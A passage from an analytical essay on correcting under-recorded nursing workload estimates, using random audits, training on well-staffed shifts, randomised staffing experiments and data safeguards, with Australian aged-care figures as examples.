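A care home resident's class can stay roughly right for months, so a wait for the assessor is tolerable. Between October 2022 and early November 2024, assessors completed 88% of assessments within 28 days, according to the Department of Health and Aged Care's *Residential Aged Care Funding Assessments Dashboard* (2024). Most hospital patients would have gone home within that time. Care-minute targets lag further, because those for October to December use residents' classes from June to August. The department acknowledges in its guidance that a target may at times differ from residents' actual needs.

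Wards also score patients far more often than outside assessors could. Assessors across Australia completed 14,890 assessments in June 2026. A single 30-bed ward that scores its patients three times a day produces nearly 33,000 ratings a year, more than two months' work for the national scheme. Outsiders could still check enough of a ward's scores to correct the rest.

### Auditing a random sample of patients

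A hospital could run such an audit in five steps:

1. Choose patients and times at random, including nights and weekends, without warning the ward.
2. Send a nurse from elsewhere who does not know the model's estimate. Before opening the chart, this assessor examines the patient, talks to him and his relatives, and lists the care he requires under a written standard.
3. Convert the list into hours, using agreed times for each task.
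4. Subtract the model's estimate for the same patient, and average the differences over the sample.
5. Add this average to the model's estimate for all patients.

Suppose the model estimates an average of 5.0 hours per patient day across the hospital. For 200 audited patients, the assessors find an average of 6.0 hours and the model estimates 5.1, so the correction is 0.9 and the new hospital average is 5.9. If the differences between the assessors' and the model's figures have a standard deviation of two hours, the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.3 hours either side, which is precise enough to show that the model is too low. But if the hospital has 20 wards, each has only ten audited patients and an interval of more than an hour either side, so the audit cannot correct individual wards.

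The hospital can compare badly staffed shifts with well-staffed ones. If it audits 100 patients from each, and the model's estimates average 1.4 hours too low on the short-staffed shifts but 0.4 hours too low on the others, under-recording has probably increased with the shortage. The hospital could audit a larger share of patients on short-staffed shifts, as long as it gives them less weight in the overall average.

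Using audits to correct the model's estimates works better than adding them to its training data. In the theoretical example, replacing a tenth of the records with accurate measurements raised the estimate only from 83 to 89, because the other nine-tenths still lowered it. A correction based on audits applies to every patient, including those nobody audited.

The correction can go out of date as soon as the hospital acts on it. Suppose assessors find that a ward with an estimate of 83 needs 100. The hospital multiplies future estimates by 1.2 and raises staffing to 95. If k, the share of unmet need that goes unrecorded, is 0.8, the nurses now record 96. The old correction raises this to 115, which is 15 more than the ward needs. The hospital therefore has to audit again after staffing changes, or estimate how the correction varies with staffing.

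Assessors may also misjudge need. A nurse from the next ward may share the hospital's idea of what is normal, and an outsider may not realise how much time staff lose to a difficult building. A written standard helps because the assessor must then ask about each kind of care, including kinds that nurses on both wards have stopped providing.

### Learning from well-staffed shifts

When a shift has enough nurses to meet every patient's needs, no need goes unrecorded because it was unmet. Developers could therefore train a model only on records from these shifts, then use it to estimate need on all other shifts. This doesn't require outside assessors, but someone has to identify the adequately staffed shifts without using the estimate being tested.

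Suppose a ward needs 100 hours of nursing on each of two days and has 90. The estimate is 98 hours on Monday, when the records are fairly complete, and 88 on Tuesday, when they are poor. A rule that selects days when staffing exceeds the estimate would reject Monday and accept Tuesday, the day with the worse records. A better rule might combine rostered hours with nurses' reports that they had finished all necessary care. The Safer Nursing Care Tool illustrates the difficulty, since the wards it was based on passed a quality check that did not establish whether they had enough staff.

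Even a rule that accurately identifies shifts with enough staff selects an unrepresentative set, because a ward with a fixed number of nurses has enough of them mainly when its patients need little care. Suppose 100 light shifts need 80 hours of care each and 100 heavy ones need 120, so the average is 100. If 80 of the light shifts and 20 of the heavy ones had enough staff, the average need in the selected shifts is only 88 hours.

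Weighting can correct this. Each selected light shift counts as 1.25 shifts and each selected heavy one as five, which brings the average back to 100. The developers have to tell heavy shifts from light ones using information that doesn't depend on staffing, such as age, diagnosis or recent surgery. If none of the heavy shifts had enough staff, weighting cannot help, because the model would have to estimate the needs of the sickest patients from those of healthier ones.

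Well-staffed shifts may be more useful for testing a model than for training it. Developers could match patients of similar age, diagnosis and time since surgery, and compare their recorded need on well-staffed and short-staffed shifts. If recorded need is lower on the short-staffed shifts, under-recording is a likely cause. But managers also send extra nurses to sicker patients, which could produce the same pattern.

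### Changing staffing at random

Random allocation removes the connection between staffing and need. Suppose a hospital group takes a large number of comparable wards and draws lots to decide which have 80 hours of nursing a day and which have 90. The first group records an average need of 84 hours and the second 92. Ten extra hours of staffing have added eight hours to the records, so the slope is 0.8. In the model of the loop, recorded need is

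r = (1 − k)n + ks,

where n is need and s is staffing, so the slope is k. Subtracting 0.8 × 80 from 84 leaves an intercept of 20, which equals (1 − k)n. Dividing 20 by 0.2 gives a need of 100 hours. Neither group had 100 hours of nursing or recorded a need of 100.

The result is very sensitive to small errors:

| Change to the example | Recorded need at 80 hours | Recorded need at 90 hours | Calculated k | Calculated need |
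|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84 | 92 | 0.8 | 100 |
| Second group records one hour less | 84 | 91 | 0.7 | 93 |
| Second group records one hour more | 84 | 93 | 0.9 | 120 |
| All scores 10% too high | 92.4 | 101.2 | 0.88 | 183 |

A difference of one hour either way could easily be chance. If recorded need varies between comparable wards with a standard deviation of five hours, then even with 50 wards in each group the 95% interval for k runs from about 0.6 to 1.0. Need is about 90 when k is 0.6, and the calculation gives no answer when k is 1.0. Hospitals would get more precise results by alternating the two staffing levels on the same wards, in random order, because lasting differences between wards would cancel out.

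Score inflation is worse because more data do not reduce it. The first and last rows of the table have the same patients and staffing, but modestly exaggerated scores in the last row raise the calculated need from 100 to 183. Anyone who uses this method should first audit the scores for inflation.

The calculation also extends a straight line beyond any staffing level the hospital has tried, which assumes that each extra hour of staffing adds the same amount to the records at every level. Suppose patients really need 94 hours, and the records become complete at that point. The two groups could still record 84 and 92, and the line would still give an estimate of 100.

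Including wards staffed at 100 and 110 hours would test this. If need is 100, recorded need should rise until staffing reaches 100 and then level off. This bend would appear at the same staffing level even if every score were 10% too high, so its position is much better evidence than the extended line. The bend may be hard to see, because need varies from day to day and nurses with spare time may chart more than they have to.

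To protect patients, the hospital should create the difference in staffing by adding nurses rather than removing them. If it has money for new posts but cannot fill them all at once, it can draw lots to decide which wards get them first. The plan to add nurses to Kenyan neonatal units would provide similar data if the researchers compared those units with otherwise similar ones. Accidental variation in staffing, such as that caused by rounding to a whole number of nurses, can also help. Sick leave is less suitable, since nurses may be more likely to fall ill after a run of heavy shifts.

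### Safeguards for everyday use

All three designs are easier if the hospital stores the staffing level with every patient record. It should count the nurses who were present, including those from other wards, and record the time of each event separately from the time somebody charted it. Analysts could then check whether recorded need falls on short-staffed shifts and whether late entries make up the difference, which they couldn't do with only a monthly staffing total.

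The software should also mark missing data as missing. A blank turning chart could mean that the patient needs no help, that nobody turned him, or that nobody wrote it down. Suppose 20 patients have entries that average 60 minutes of help with moving, and ten have blanks. Counting the blanks as zero gives a total of 1,200 minutes. Filling them with the average gives 1,800, but that may also be wrong, because nurses may have left blanks for the patients who kept them busiest. If each of the ten patients with blanks could need up to 120 minutes, the total is between 1,200 and 2,400, and a manager who sees that range knows that the ward needs a visit.

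Nurses need a way to report a shortage that doesn't go through the workload score. At the end of a shift, the hospital could briefly ask them which necessary care they had to leave undone, and send the answers to somebody outside the ward. Since busy nurses often don't file reports, the hospital should ask nurses on a random selection of shifts, follow up with those who don't reply, and treat any remaining gaps as missing answers rather than as evidence that no care was missed. Patients and relatives could answer a similar question about washing, meals and waiting for the toilet.

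Assessors also need a way to object when the rules give a poor result. Aged Care Insite reports that the Australian government moved to shut down debate on a 2026 opposition bill to restore "human override" in aged care needs assessments. Overrides can reintroduce inflated estimates, but a hospital can limit this by recording the reason for each override and auditing a sample. If assessors keep overriding the result for the same kind of patient, the tool probably omits something.

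Finally, hospitals should check the level of the scores as well as their order. UCLA's yearly comparison of rankings tests only the order. An inexpensive way to check the level is to have staff score the same written or filmed cases every year. Because the cases don't change, a change in the average score means the scoring has drifted. This check would have detected the Australian change in the rating of dementia at once. But fixed cases contain all the information the scorer needs, so they cannot show what nurses fail to chart on a busy ward.

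### Cost, delay and new gaming

Outside assessment is expensive per patient, but an audit needs few patients. At 45 minutes each, auditing 200 patients every quarter would take 600 hours a year. Scoring by hand takes about half an hour per ward per day, or 3,650 hours a year for 20 wards, so the audit would take about a sixth of the time hospitals already spend on scores. Australia expected its reform to save providers and others about A$225 million a year in regulatory costs, though the government also has to pay the assessors. Random changes in staffing cost far more because they involve hiring nurses, but a hospital that already plans to hire them would pay extra only for the lottery and the analysis.

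Delay is a serious objection to sending an assessor before each staffing decision, but it matters less if assessors only correct the model. The software can update its estimate every hour using a correction from last quarter's audit, provided that staffing and charting have not changed much since. A hospital that moves to a new record system or opens a different kind of ward should audit again before relying on the estimates.

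When outsiders rate need, gaming is likely to shift to other figures that homes report. In Australia, where outsiders now rate the residents, homes still report how many minutes of care they deliver. Since April 2026, part of the funding for most city homes has depended on meeting targets for those minutes. At the price IHACPA recommends from October 2026, this part is worth about A$34 per resident per day, or A$1.25 million a year for a home with 100 residents. An impact analysis from the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2025) therefore included extra checks in case homes misreport their minutes.

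On a hospital ward, nurses might chart more carefully when an assessor is present. Unannounced visits would reduce this, and the hospital could compare charting on audited shifts with charting on the shifts before and after. Assessors can skip steps too, particularly if the hospital pays them per visit, so some patients should have a second assessor from a different organisation. If the two see the patient separately and consult different staff, they will agree less than in the Australian reviews, but their agreement will be better evidence that they have found what the patient needs.
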